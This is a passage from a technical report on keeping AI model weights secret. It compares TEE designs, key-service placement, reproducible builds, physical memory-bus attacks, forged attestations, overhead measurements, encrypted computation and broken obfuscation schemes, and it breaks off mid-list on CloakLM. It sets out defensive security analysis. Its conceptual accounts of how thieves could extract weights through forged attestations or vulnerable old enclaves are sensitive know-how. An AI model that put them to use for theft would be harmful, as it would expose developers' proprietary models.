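The first arrangement has the smallest trusted base, and Thiergart and colleagues ask chip makers for something close to it in their SL5 draft. NVIDIA's current products generally use the second. According to NVIDIA, the H100 sets up a secure session with its driver, which runs inside the processor's TEE, and encrypted data pass between them through a staging area called a bounce buffer. The encryption protects the link against a recording attack like Hermes, but the weights are readable inside the processor's TEE before they reach the GPU, so a flaw in that TEE can expose them even if the GPU is secure.

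Bridging works with accelerators that have no TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it does not provide complete protection. The accelerator still needs some protection of its own, such as a way to disable memory dumps.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design for accelerators that do not fully support confidential computing. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often. A small loader on a separate virtual machine decrypts data, sends it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is supposed to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed them.

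This arrangement would let Anthropic update much of its engine without changing the loader. Anthropic says its confidentiality requirements would then hold whatever the rest of the system does, as long as the loader runs correctly. But confidentiality also depends on the signed programs. An attacker who controls the untrusted side might be able to extract the weights unless the loader or the programs prevent the composition attack that Thiergart and colleagues describe.

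### Where to keep the key

The key service determines which machines are trusted, so anyone who controls it can bypass the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it.

The most convenient option is the key service of the cloud that runs the model, which may already be able to check that cloud's attestations. However, it is vulnerable to the compromised AWS administrator account from the earlier example. Even if the policy releases the key only to an enclave with an approved fingerprint, that account can edit the policy, so the attacker can decrypt the weights without breaking the TEE or forging an attestation.

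The caps on the serving machines would not slow this theft, because the encrypted file comes from storage. Requiring a second person to approve policy changes would stop an attacker with only one account, but not the cloud provider, which runs the key service and could technically use the key itself.

A developer can avoid both problems by running the key service on its own machine, either in its own building or with a different cloud provider. But then it has to build a secure key service and write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake in that code could let a malicious enclave pass. The serving machines also depend on an outside connection. If that connection fails, running replicas can continue, but any that restart can't load their weights.

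The third possibility is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key originates there and never leaves the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 to mean that developers effectively have to do this. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage. The developer could keep the key in the memory of an enclave that never shuts down, but a power failure would destroy the key unless other enclaves had copies. Every enclave that passes on the key has to check the recipient's attestation, so the approval rules still need protection from tampering.

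### Reproducible builds

A key service can check the fingerprint of the program a machine runs, but the fingerprint does not show what the program does. Reading the source code is not enough, because the machine runs a compiled version, and an attacker who controls the build server could add code that copies the weights.

A reproducible build always produces exactly the same file from the same source code. The developer, the cloud provider and an outside auditor can each build the enclave and compare fingerprints. If one build server has added something, its result will differ from the others. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as compilers that record the time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every step has to be reproducible, including packaging the finished program into an enclave.

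Where this is not possible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source code, or relying on an enclave that an independent party has built and checked. None of these methods finds a flaw already in the source code. They can also miss a backdoor that a compromised compiler inserts on everyone's machine.

The need for outside checks depends on whose secret the enclave protects. A developer that builds an enclave to protect its own weights mainly has to worry about a dishonest employee or an intruder on the build server. Anthropic's multiple reviewers help with the dishonest employee, and a second, independent build would help with the intruder. A user who sends private data to the same enclave also has to worry about the developer, so needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's word.

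Cohere tries to provide such evidence for its service with open-source code and a reproducible build. It acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware maker and the cloud platform is closed-source. Attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and identify its version, but customers cannot inspect its code.

### Old enclaves with valid approval

Fixing a flaw in an enclave does not protect the weights if the key service still accepts the old version. Suppose version 1 has a bug that lets a request run code, and the developer installs a corrected version 2 on every machine. An attacker who controls a host can start version 1 again. The hardware correctly reports version 1, the key service releases the key because that version is still on its approved list, and the attacker uses the bug to read the weights.

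Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The remedy is to remove the old fingerprint from the policy, but if updating the fleet of 1,250 machines takes 50 hours, both versions are in service during that time. If the developer removes version 1's fingerprint at the start, any machine still running that version will fail to reload its weights after a crash. If the developer waits until the end, the flaw remains usable throughout the update. Keeping version 1 approved after that, in case version 2 causes problems, leaves the flaw usable for even longer.

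Removal also comes too late if an attacker has already used the old enclave to get the data key. The developer can re-encrypt its own files with a new key, but the old key still decrypts any copy the attacker took earlier.

### Hosting closed models on other companies' machines

With these techniques, developers can let someone else run a closed model without giving them the weights. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for doing this on customers' sites.

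In the version for virtual machines, the developer builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The operator prepares the hardware and starts the image. The verifier rejects outdated evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and unapproved GPU settings. If every check passes, the key service releases the key and the model starts accepting requests. A version for containers, which NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* dates to June 2026, runs each group of containers in its own small confidential virtual machine.

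The developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers. This helps a bank with confidential records, but the developer also cannot watch for misuse unless it builds automatic checks into the approved software.

The key service is a delicate part of this design because the developer loads the key into a service on the premises. NVIDIA says the developer still controls the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if another party runs the key service and only software rules protect it, the promise to the model's owner is broken, because whoever runs the service's host can technically decrypt the weights. The customer's administrators must therefore be unable to open the service or change its policy. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one tested version that uses products from Fortanix, a security company, and allows for other suppliers.

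NVIDIA offers another mode for AI developers that rent whole machines. The developer doesn't have to trust the infrastructure owner, but NVIDIA states that it must still trust its own host software and administrators. This mode suits a developer that worries more about the infrastructure owner than about its own staff. It does little against an insider or intruder with the developer's administrator rights.

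In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt a model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a process much like the one above. The machine requests a single-use challenge, and its attestation ties the challenge to the running program and to a fresh key. The developer can later withdraw its approval, which blocks future key releases. Weights already in memory stay there until the machine stops, unless the machine's software has to renew the permission.

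The reference software passes the standard's 91 public tests. These tests use made-up evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so they show that the software follows its own rules, but not that real hardware protects a model. The public demonstration runs the key service and the workload in one ordinary program with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two clouds. Help Net Security says a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. The standard is still a developer preview, and a company would have to test it on its own machines before trusting it with valuable weights.

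### Protecting prompts is not the same as protecting weights

Many providers of confidential services promise to protect users' data but say little about weights. Apple, Google and Meta run private-AI clouds, in which a TEE processes users' requests so that the company cannot read them. A system that protects weights may use the same hardware, but a different party has to check the attestation.

To protect users' data, the user's software checks the enclave. In Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, it verifies the enclave through an Intel service before sending a prompt, and refuses to connect if the code is not what it expects. To protect the weights, the developer's key service has to check the enclave before releasing the decryption key. An inference service that lets only users check the enclave may still leave readable weights elsewhere.

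A provider can also do the reverse, decrypting prompts at its gateway while keeping the weights inside the enclave. Anthropic's design protects both, but prompts have to be readable on the server that turns text into tokens as well as in the trusted loader. The weights are readable only from the loader onwards.

The public promises about Apple's Private Cloud Compute also concern users' data. NVIDIA says that part of it will run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, and presents the confidential mode as protection for users. Apple would have good reason to hide its weights from Google as well, but these promises don't establish that it does.

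### What developers say they have deployed

The table collects public statements about large developers' models. It shows what each company or its supplier claims, which outsiders have not necessarily verified.

| Developer | Arrangement | What it is said to protect | Stated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trusted loader for its own inference servers | Weights and users' data | In development in June 2025 |
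| Google | Gemini on customers' premises, on NVIDIA Blackwell systems | The model and customers' data | Announced in April 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | Models on customers' premises, on Dell systems | Weights and customers' data | In use, according to NVIDIA |
| Apple | Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud | Users' data | Collaboration announced |

The strongest claims about protecting weights concern machines on customers' premises, where the developer has the most reason to distrust the operator. IT-Online's *Nvidia brings agentic AI reasoning to Google Cloud* (2025) reports that the confidential mode protects customers' prompts and guards the Gemini models against unauthorised access. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that SpaceXAI and Dell use the mode to protect proprietary weights. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and its short description omits how many machines are involved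 and who holds the keys.

Anthropic's statement is more detailed and more cautious. In June 2025, the company said that its work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict specific features. The planned loader would prove which code it was running, but Anthropic would still rely on its computing suppliers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted host memory with accelerators were not yet well established. A malicious cloud provider could therefore still reach the weights. The design would mainly keep out intruders and insiders who controlled other parts of Anthropic's system.

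Suppliers have since made more suitable hardware available. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* reported that Google Cloud would be among the first to offer NVIDIA's confidential mode across an entire rack, on machines that customers rent whole. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said the same month that it planned to add protection for data in use, starting with some of its whole-machine rentals. Neither announcement shows that a leading developer has moved its main public service to such machines.

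## How well does confidential computing hold up, and what does it cost?

Confidential computing stops most people who control a host's software from reading the weights. It offers less protection against people with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers broke the trusted execution environments of recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. Confidential computing now reduces throughput by roughly 1% to 5% for large models on well-tuned software, though the loss can exceed a third on standard software.

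### What the vendors exclude

NVIDIA's design for customers' sites leaves several threats out of scope. Four of them could expose weights: flawed inference code inside the TEE, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, physical attacks, and side channels. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the time an operation takes, that lets an outsider infer data they cannot read directly. The operator can also switch the machine off, which interrupts the service but exposes nothing.

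Better hardware cannot remove the first two risks, because a TEE protects whatever program the key service approves, including a flawed or malicious one.

The confidential mode stops some physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how it works on NVIDIA's H100 from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. The threat model it describes includes attackers who record the PCIe link, replace the GPU's firmware or take the GPU out of the machine, but excludes more sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe HBM.

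The GPU's protection also depends on the main processor's TEE, which handles the weights first and configures the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite works published between 2022 and 2026 on security flaws in these TEEs, eight on AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX. Some attacks use malicious interrupts, while others infer data from the processor's performance counters. The vendors need to correct such flaws through firmware and microcode updates, which only help once the operator installs them.

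### GPU memory and the links around it

Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the GPU's memory (HBM). Biderman, Narayan and Ré write in *Mind the Trust Gap*, a Stanford study of private chat, that it encrypts all code and data on the GPU. Gu and colleagues write that data must be in plaintext in memory while the GPU works on them, and Jain and colleagues report that the mode only controls access. The accounts from Gu's and Jain's teams are more convincing because they deal with the protection itself, while the Stanford team mainly measured speed.

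A hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing the protected part of HBM, and the GPU's copying hardware encrypts data it moves from there to unprotected memory. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers. In normal mode, 7.9% returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document what the registers at those 1,042 locations do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they matter.

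HBM sits in the same package as the GPU's processor, under protective layers. Opening the package to reach it would probably destroy the chip. The main processor's memory is much easier to reach because it sits on removable modules.

Gu and colleagues also found signals that the host can still see. The GPU's driver encrypts the contents of its commands but not all the information about them, so an attacker can follow the commands and might reorder, repeat or drop them. The time a memory transfer takes can reveal its size. The researchers did not recover any weights from either leak. However, they could not fully examine the path that carries weights to the GPU, because NVIDIA's CUDA software, much of which is closed-source, manages it.

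The H100's confidential mode for several GPUs leaves NVLink, the connection between GPUs, unencrypted for speed, whereas Blackwell can encrypt it. Leaving it unencrypted puts users' data at more risk than weights, because NVLink normally carries intermediate results. Traffic between racks needs separate encryption even on newer chips.

Confidential mode also makes it harder to spread a service over several machines. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so the data have to pass through the main processor on each side. This slows disaggregated serving in particular, though they did not measure by how much.

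A newer standard would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine. Linux gained initial support for it in February 2026, but NVIDIA's drivers did not yet use it on Hopper or Blackwell, according to Gu and colleagues.

### Three physical attacks on server processors

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 targeted the main processor's memory. In each, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* reports that an American team and a European team published the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, within days of each other. The American team then extended its work to newer hardware with the third attack, TEE.fail.

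These attacks work because server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Someone who records the memory traffic cannot decrypt it directly, but can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026) that Intel's earlier chips for personal computers used stronger encryption, but for no more than 512 MB of memory. Intel weakened the encryption so that servers could protect up to 1 TB.

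| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Did they defeat attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Probably about $50 | Mainly the ability to tamper with protected memory | Yes |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs a machine's attestations | Yes |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | On Intel, a key that certifies attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine | Yes on Intel |

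SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the interposers for the first two attacks cost $50 to $1,000. SecurityWeek gives just under $1,000 for WireTap, so the $50 figure is presumably for Battering RAM. According to the WireTap team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity.

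The TEE.fail attack matters for model weights mainly because it works against Intel's TDX, which operators combine with NVIDIA's confidential mode. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

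The attacker needs more than brief physical access to the server, since the team also modified the operating system to control what the processor did. Once the equipment is in place, the attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

TEE.fail showed that a GPU workload running without any TEE could pass the checks of a tool for running confidential applications. The researchers did this without breaking NVIDIA's chips. They forged an Intel attestation and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

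Intel and AMD both regard these attacks as outside their guarantees. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption hardware, and they expect this kind of attack to work for the foreseeable future. Operators therefore have to protect affected processors with locks, guards and control over who handles the machines.

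### What a forged attestation gives a thief

A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor relies on the secrecy of every such processor's keys. Suppose a thief has copied the encrypted 1 TB example model from a cache. They buy a second-hand server, extract its processor's key at home, and forge a report that the server runs the developer's approved program, with their own public key in the report. If the service also checks the GPU, the thief may be able to borrow GPU evidence from another machine. The service then encrypts the data key with the thief's public key, and the thief uses it to decrypt the entire model.

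The thief never enters the developer's data centre, and the TEEs there keep working as designed. A fresh random number from the key service doesn't help, because the thief can sign a new report that contains it. Limits on the servers' outbound traffic don't help either.

According to the Ethereum post, the TEE.fail team forged a report that verified at "UpToDate", Intel's highest level of trust, even though its fingerprints were meaningless. A key service would have rejected those fingerprints, but a thief could have entered the approved ones instead.

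An attacker with physical access may be able to steal keys without forging anything. Chuang and colleagues used their equipment to extract the private key of a machine in the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data inside SGX. They then used that key to obtain the master key that all of the network's validators share. A developer that uses one data key for every replica of a model takes a similar risk.

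Reading the weights themselves with an interposer looks much harder. According to Intel, the attack builds a dictionary of ciphertexts for data with few possible values. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. Each block of the example model would hold 16 weights, so few blocks would repeat. A 32-byte decryption key is a far more practical target than the weights.

Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some blockchain services are adopting. The service can verify that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. A fleet of 1,250 machines with two processors each would need a list of 2,500 processors. The thief's second-hand server would then fail the check, so the thief would have to attack a listed machine in a guarded building.

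A list of machines does not help much on customers' premises, because a customer who wants the weights already has a listed machine. A more promising remedy is to encrypt the data key for the accelerator instead of the main processor, as in the accelerator-only design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. A forged Intel report would then not be enough to obtain the weights.

### How much speed the protection costs

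Asad and Grunseid ran the most detailed tests so far, on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They ran each workload on that server with and without confidential mode. They work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also report unfavorable results. The Stanford team used a single H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

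| Workload | GPUs | Requests at once | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 3 billion weights | 1 H100 | 4–16 | 28.5% |
| Model with 8 billion weights | 1 H100 | 4–16 | 4.6% |
| Model with 32 billion weights | 1 H100 | Average over 1–128 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 B200 | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), adapted software | 4 B200 | 32 | 1.5% |
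| The same model and software | 8 B200 | 32 | About 3% |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 8 B200 | 32 | 14% |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights | 8 B200 | – | 13% |

The two results for models with 8 billion weights show that a single percentage is a poor guide to how much confidential computing slows inference. The B200 is the newer chip, yet it lost far more speed, mainly because of the serving software. SGLang normally reads finished tokens back from the GPU while the GPU computes the next ones. In confidential mode, the read blocks other work, so the GPU waits. Asad and Grunseid moved the read to a separate worker, which removed almost all of the slowdown.

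Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 10% to 20% extra delay to explain why most inference runs without confidential computing. The newer results weaken that argument for large models if the operator adapts the software.

### Why the figures differ

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. It adds delays when the processor gives the GPU work and when data cross a link.

Each time the processor sends the GPU a task, the encrypted exchange adds about 12 microseconds. With Qwen3.5-9B and eight requests at once, the vLLM engine sent about 185 tasks per forward pass, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a pass that normally took 4.51. Throughput fell by a third. For the 1 TB example model with 500 users, the same added delay would lengthen a forward pass of about 36 milliseconds by only 6%. The true figure might be higher, because the added delay per task was longer when Asad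 and Grunseid used eight GPUs.

Engineers can reduce this slowdown by recording a sequence of tasks and sending the whole sequence to the GPU at once. In a simplified test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Small transfers are also inefficient, because setting up the encryption takes 3 to 6 microseconds regardless of their size. The encryption itself slows large transfers. *PipeLLM* (2024), an early attempt to speed up confidential serving, explains that the processor has to encrypt data again for the GPU because NVIDIA's encryption is separate from the virtual machine's own memory encryption. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core does this for each GPU, which limited transfers to between 3.5 and 10 GB per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB per second without confidential mode.

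At those speeds, loading 125 GB of weights onto each accelerator would take 13 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.4. That delay matters little if it happens only at startup, but a service that keeps customers' adapters in host memory would face a delay each time it loaded one. Copying 0.5 GB of an adapter to an accelerator would take 50 to 140 milliseconds instead of about 10.

Encryption on NVLink causes a slowdown that software cannot remove. It reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18%, and small writes took about four times as long. The GPUs exchange most data while they process a prompt, so the slowdown is greatest for short answers. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, it fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens in one set of runs, though repeated runs at the longer length averaged about 3%. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead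 of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the output.

Start-up checks add a fixed delay. Biderman and colleagues found that a user's software took 2 to 6 seconds to verify the processor and GPU at the beginning of a chat. That delay is noticeable before a short conversation, but a developer's key service normally runs its check only once per start-up.

At Anthropic's level of spending on serving in the first half of 2026, replacing a 3% loss of output would cost about $74 million, and replacing a 35% loss about $1.3 billion. These estimates assume that the whole service previously ran without confidential computing and that every chip would lose the same share of output. Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's tools for measuring the GPU's work in detail, because they could leak protected data. Engineers would have to find performance problems from the host's side, which could slow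 improvements to the serving engine.

None of these tests covers a model with a trillion weights or a service spread over several machines. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid tested had 397 billion weights. Its slowdown on eight GPUs ranged from 11% with 4,000-token prompts to 2% with 32,000-token prompts.

### Which attackers it stops

How well confidential computing protects against a remote intruder depends on where they break in. An intruder who takes over the host through a management tool or a driver flaw finds only ciphertext outside the TEE. One who exploits the inference engine through a request is already inside the TEE, so operators still need safe parsing and limits on outbound traffic.

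A cloud administrator controls the host from the start but cannot normally read the TEE's memory. They can try the known software attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP, and they may delay the updates that fix the vulnerabilities. The developer can release keys only to machines with recent firmware, though this does not stop unpublished attacks. If the same administrator can change the policy for releasing keys, the TEE offers little protection.

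A technician who taps the PCIe link gets only encrypted data. An interposer on the main processor's memory works better, but TEE.fail also required control of the operating system, so the technician would need administrator rights or an accomplice. They would probably also have to shut the server down to install the device, and an alert operator could investigate the shutdown. A customer who hosts the model controls the building and the machine and has plenty of time, so confidential computing is weakest in the setting where developers most need it.

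A state can afford much more. Thiergart and colleagues describe attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. Such a state could destroy many GPUs while it learned to probe HBM. If it had influence over a chip maker, it might not have to touch the machine. It could obtain copies of the keys that identify genuine chips, or have the manufacturer sign firmware with a backdoor. The attestation would then look valid, because it relies on trust in the manufacturer.

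In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with relying on TEEs. Using several suppliers only partly solves it. Thiergart and colleagues ask for two network encryptors from different suppliers in series, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Accelerators cannot provide the same protection because each one has to hold its share of the weights in readable form, so a backdoor in one supplier's chip is enough to expose that share.

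## Can weights be hidden without trusted hardware?

Without trusted hardware, no published method yet runs a large model at a useful speed while hiding its weights from every machine that runs it. Cryptography gives the strongest protection but makes generation thousands of times slower, and the fastest recent cryptographic systems protect only the user's prompt. Splitting the work between a small protected environment and ordinary accelerators is much faster, but researchers have repeatedly broken the methods used to disguise the weights on the accelerators. Shuffling the weights in memory takes little compute but probably only delays a capable thief.

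### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption preserves the regularities that ordinary ciphers destroy, so a server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. Suppose the secret key is 1,000, and a user encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key. The input (5, 1) from the earlier example might become 37,005 and 12,001. The server applies the weights 2 and −3:

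2 × 37,005 − 3 × 12,001 = 38,007

The user divides by the key and keeps the remainder, 7, which is the correct answer. The input stayed hidden from the server, but the server needed the weights in readable form.

The developer could encrypt the weights too, for example as 8,002 and 4,997. The server would then compute 8,002 × 37,005 + 4,997 × 12,001 = 356,083,007, which also leaves a remainder of 7. But the result is much longer and would grow with every layer.

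This toy scheme is easy to break. Real schemes add small random errors for security, and a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports that this refresh, called bootstrapping, takes about 0.37 seconds on an H100. That is about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. CKKS, the usual scheme for language models, can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so engineers have to approximate the model's other operations with polynomials.

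### What encrypted inference costs

The time needed for inference under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) fell quickly in 2026. In September, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, reported processing a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, in 366 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. By November, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, had reduced the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds, or 25.3 seconds on eight H100s.

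Those times cover only processing the prompt, and generating the answer takes much longer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours and cost about $28 at DeepSeek's assumed GPU rental price. An H100 can read the same model's 16 GB of unencrypted weights in about 5 milliseconds, so encryption makes generation roughly 20,000 times slower if the two GPUs are comparable.

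Kanpak and Unat's system needs 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small. By their formula, bootstrapping alone would take about 26 minutes per token for the much larger Llama-3-8B with a short context. The system also chooses each token under encryption, so the user can go offline while the server works.

All four systems keep the weights in plaintext on the server. Fan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not protect the weights. Yu and colleagues aim to hide the weights from the user, but a developer that rents machines needs to hide them from the server's operator.

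*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the server holds encrypted weights. This would be even slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one (*General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*, 2026).

If the weights are encrypted, whoever can decrypt the answers can also decrypt the weights, so the developer would have to keep the key and decrypt every answer itself. A malicious server could then send the developer pieces of the encrypted model in place of answers, and the developer would decrypt them for an accomplice posing as a customer. The four systems above don't address such attacks, and those with a stated threat model assume that the server follows the protocol.

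### Dividing each number among several parties

Multi-party computation lets several computers calculate with numbers that none of them knows. Suppose two servers count like a clock that returns to 0 after 99. The developer splits the weight 2 into random shares of 61 and 41, which add up to 102, or 2 on this clock. It splits −3, which is the same as 97, into 30 and 67. Each server gets one share of each weight and applies it to the input (5, 1):

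- Server A computes 5 × 61 + 1 × 30 = 335, or 35 on the clock.
- Server B computes 5 × 41 + 1 × 67 = 272, or 72 on the clock.

Together, 35 and 72 make 107, or 7. Neither server can work out the weights from its own shares, because they are random numbers.

The servers need an extra step if the input is secret too. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the servers start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. Suppose the weight w is 2, the input x is 5, a is 7, b is 4 and c is 28. The servers reveal only w − a = −5 and x − b = 1, which say nothing about w and x while a and b stay secret. They can then compute shares of the product:

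wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b) = 28 − 20 + 7 − 5 = 10

A language model needs billions of these multiplications per token, and they require fresh random numbers and messages between the servers. Zhou and colleagues report in their survey of model services that PUMA, the first such system to run a model with 7 billion weights, took about 5 minutes per token with three parties, and that most tests use much smaller models. *FuseFSS* (2026), a newer system for two servers with a GPU each, must still generate new key material for every inference.

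In the common two-party version, the parties are the user and a server that holds the weights in plaintext, which again hides the weights only from the user. To hide them from the operators, the developer has to give each operator only shares of the weights.

For the 1 TB example model, two operators would each hold 1 TB of random-looking numbers. One set alone would reveal nothing about the weights, but a thief who copied both could recover the weights by adding the sets together. The operators would therefore need separate staff and update systems, and the developer would have to trust them not to collude.

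### Splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU

Many designs use a small amount of trusted hardware to avoid these drawbacks. A TEE on the main processor stores a secret and does the lighter computation, while an ordinary GPU does the large matrix multiplications with disguised weights. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that running small language models entirely inside a processor's TEE took about 14 times as long as running them on an unprotected GPU. The TEE caused little of this delay, because the same processor without it was already 13 times slower than the GPU.

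For example, the TEE could multiply the weights (2, −3) by a secret 4 and give the GPU (8, −12). For the input (5, 1), the GPU returns 28, and the TEE divides by 4 to get 7. The TEE can also shuffle the order of the outputs so that the GPU's owner does not know which output is which.

Adding a different random number to every weight would hide the weights better, but the TEE would then have to multiply the input by all those random numbers to correct the result, which is as much work as the original multiplication. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that several leading designs combine just four methods that take less computation. The TEE can reorder the weights, rescale them, change a few of them, or add a mask built from two thin matrices, much like a LoRA adapter.

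A split can also protect the user's prompt instead of the developer's weights. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguise the prompt but leave the weights in plaintext on the cloud's GPU, where the provider can read them. With the disguise, an attacker could reconstruct about 1.3% of tokens, down from over 97.5%.

### How researchers broke the disguises

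*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) presented an early attack on a design called ShadowNet. The attack removed the random masks and used public models to put the weights back in order. Later attacks also relied on public models, because many companies start from a published model and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the public weights are close to the secret ones.

Multiplying (2, −3) by 4 gives (8, −12) but leaves the ratio between the numbers unchanged. If the public model contains (2.1, −2.9), an attacker can recognise the match. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 attack called ArrowMatch used this weakness against five widely adopted designs. Its inventors proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret list of numbers to each group of weights. This changes the ratios, and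 ArrowMatch then did little better than an attack that could only query the model.

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak after about a year. They found that the shared list left a pattern across the whole matrix, which they could estimate and remove. They then matched at least 99.92% of the groups to the public model, without querying the secret one. The classifiers they rebuilt agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. They also showed that the mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security was invalid.

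A more complex mask weakened the attack but did not remove the pattern. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of shared lists from 64 to 512, the agreement fell from 96% to 48%, but they still matched nearly all the groups. A more complex mask also gives the TEE more work, which reduces the benefit of splitting.

Zhou, Li and colleagues then attacked all four disguises in combination. They extracted accurate copies from ArrowCloak and two other 2025 designs, TSQP and LoRO. They also proposed two new disguises that made their attack about as effective as queries alone. They tested these only against the existing attack, without adapting it to the new disguises, and do not claim that the disguises are secure in general.

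Shortcuts in the TEE's computation can also leak weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a design that saves time by reusing a fixed set of random masks. The attack recovers the secret ordering layer by layer until the attacker has all the weights.

These attacks may work less well on a leading closed model trained from scratch, because attackers have no public version to compare it with. A stolen earlier version might serve instead if it is similar enough. Both teams tested small models, and the designs are mainly for customers' own devices, so there is little evidence either way for a model with a trillion weights. Still, the repeated failures are a good reason not to depend on a disguise that nobody has proved secure.

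### CloakLM

CloakLM, the proposal by Jain and colleagues, leaves the weights unchanged but makes them harder to put back together. Normally, an inference engine loads a model's layers in order and keeps each one in long, continuous stretches of GPU memory. CloakLM disrupts this in three ways:

- It loads the layers in random order, so someone who records the PCIe link cannot tell which layer comes first.
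- It scatters the weights across physical memory in 2 MB pages. The engine still finds them because the GPU's page tables record where each page went. CloakLM can repeat the shuffle during service.
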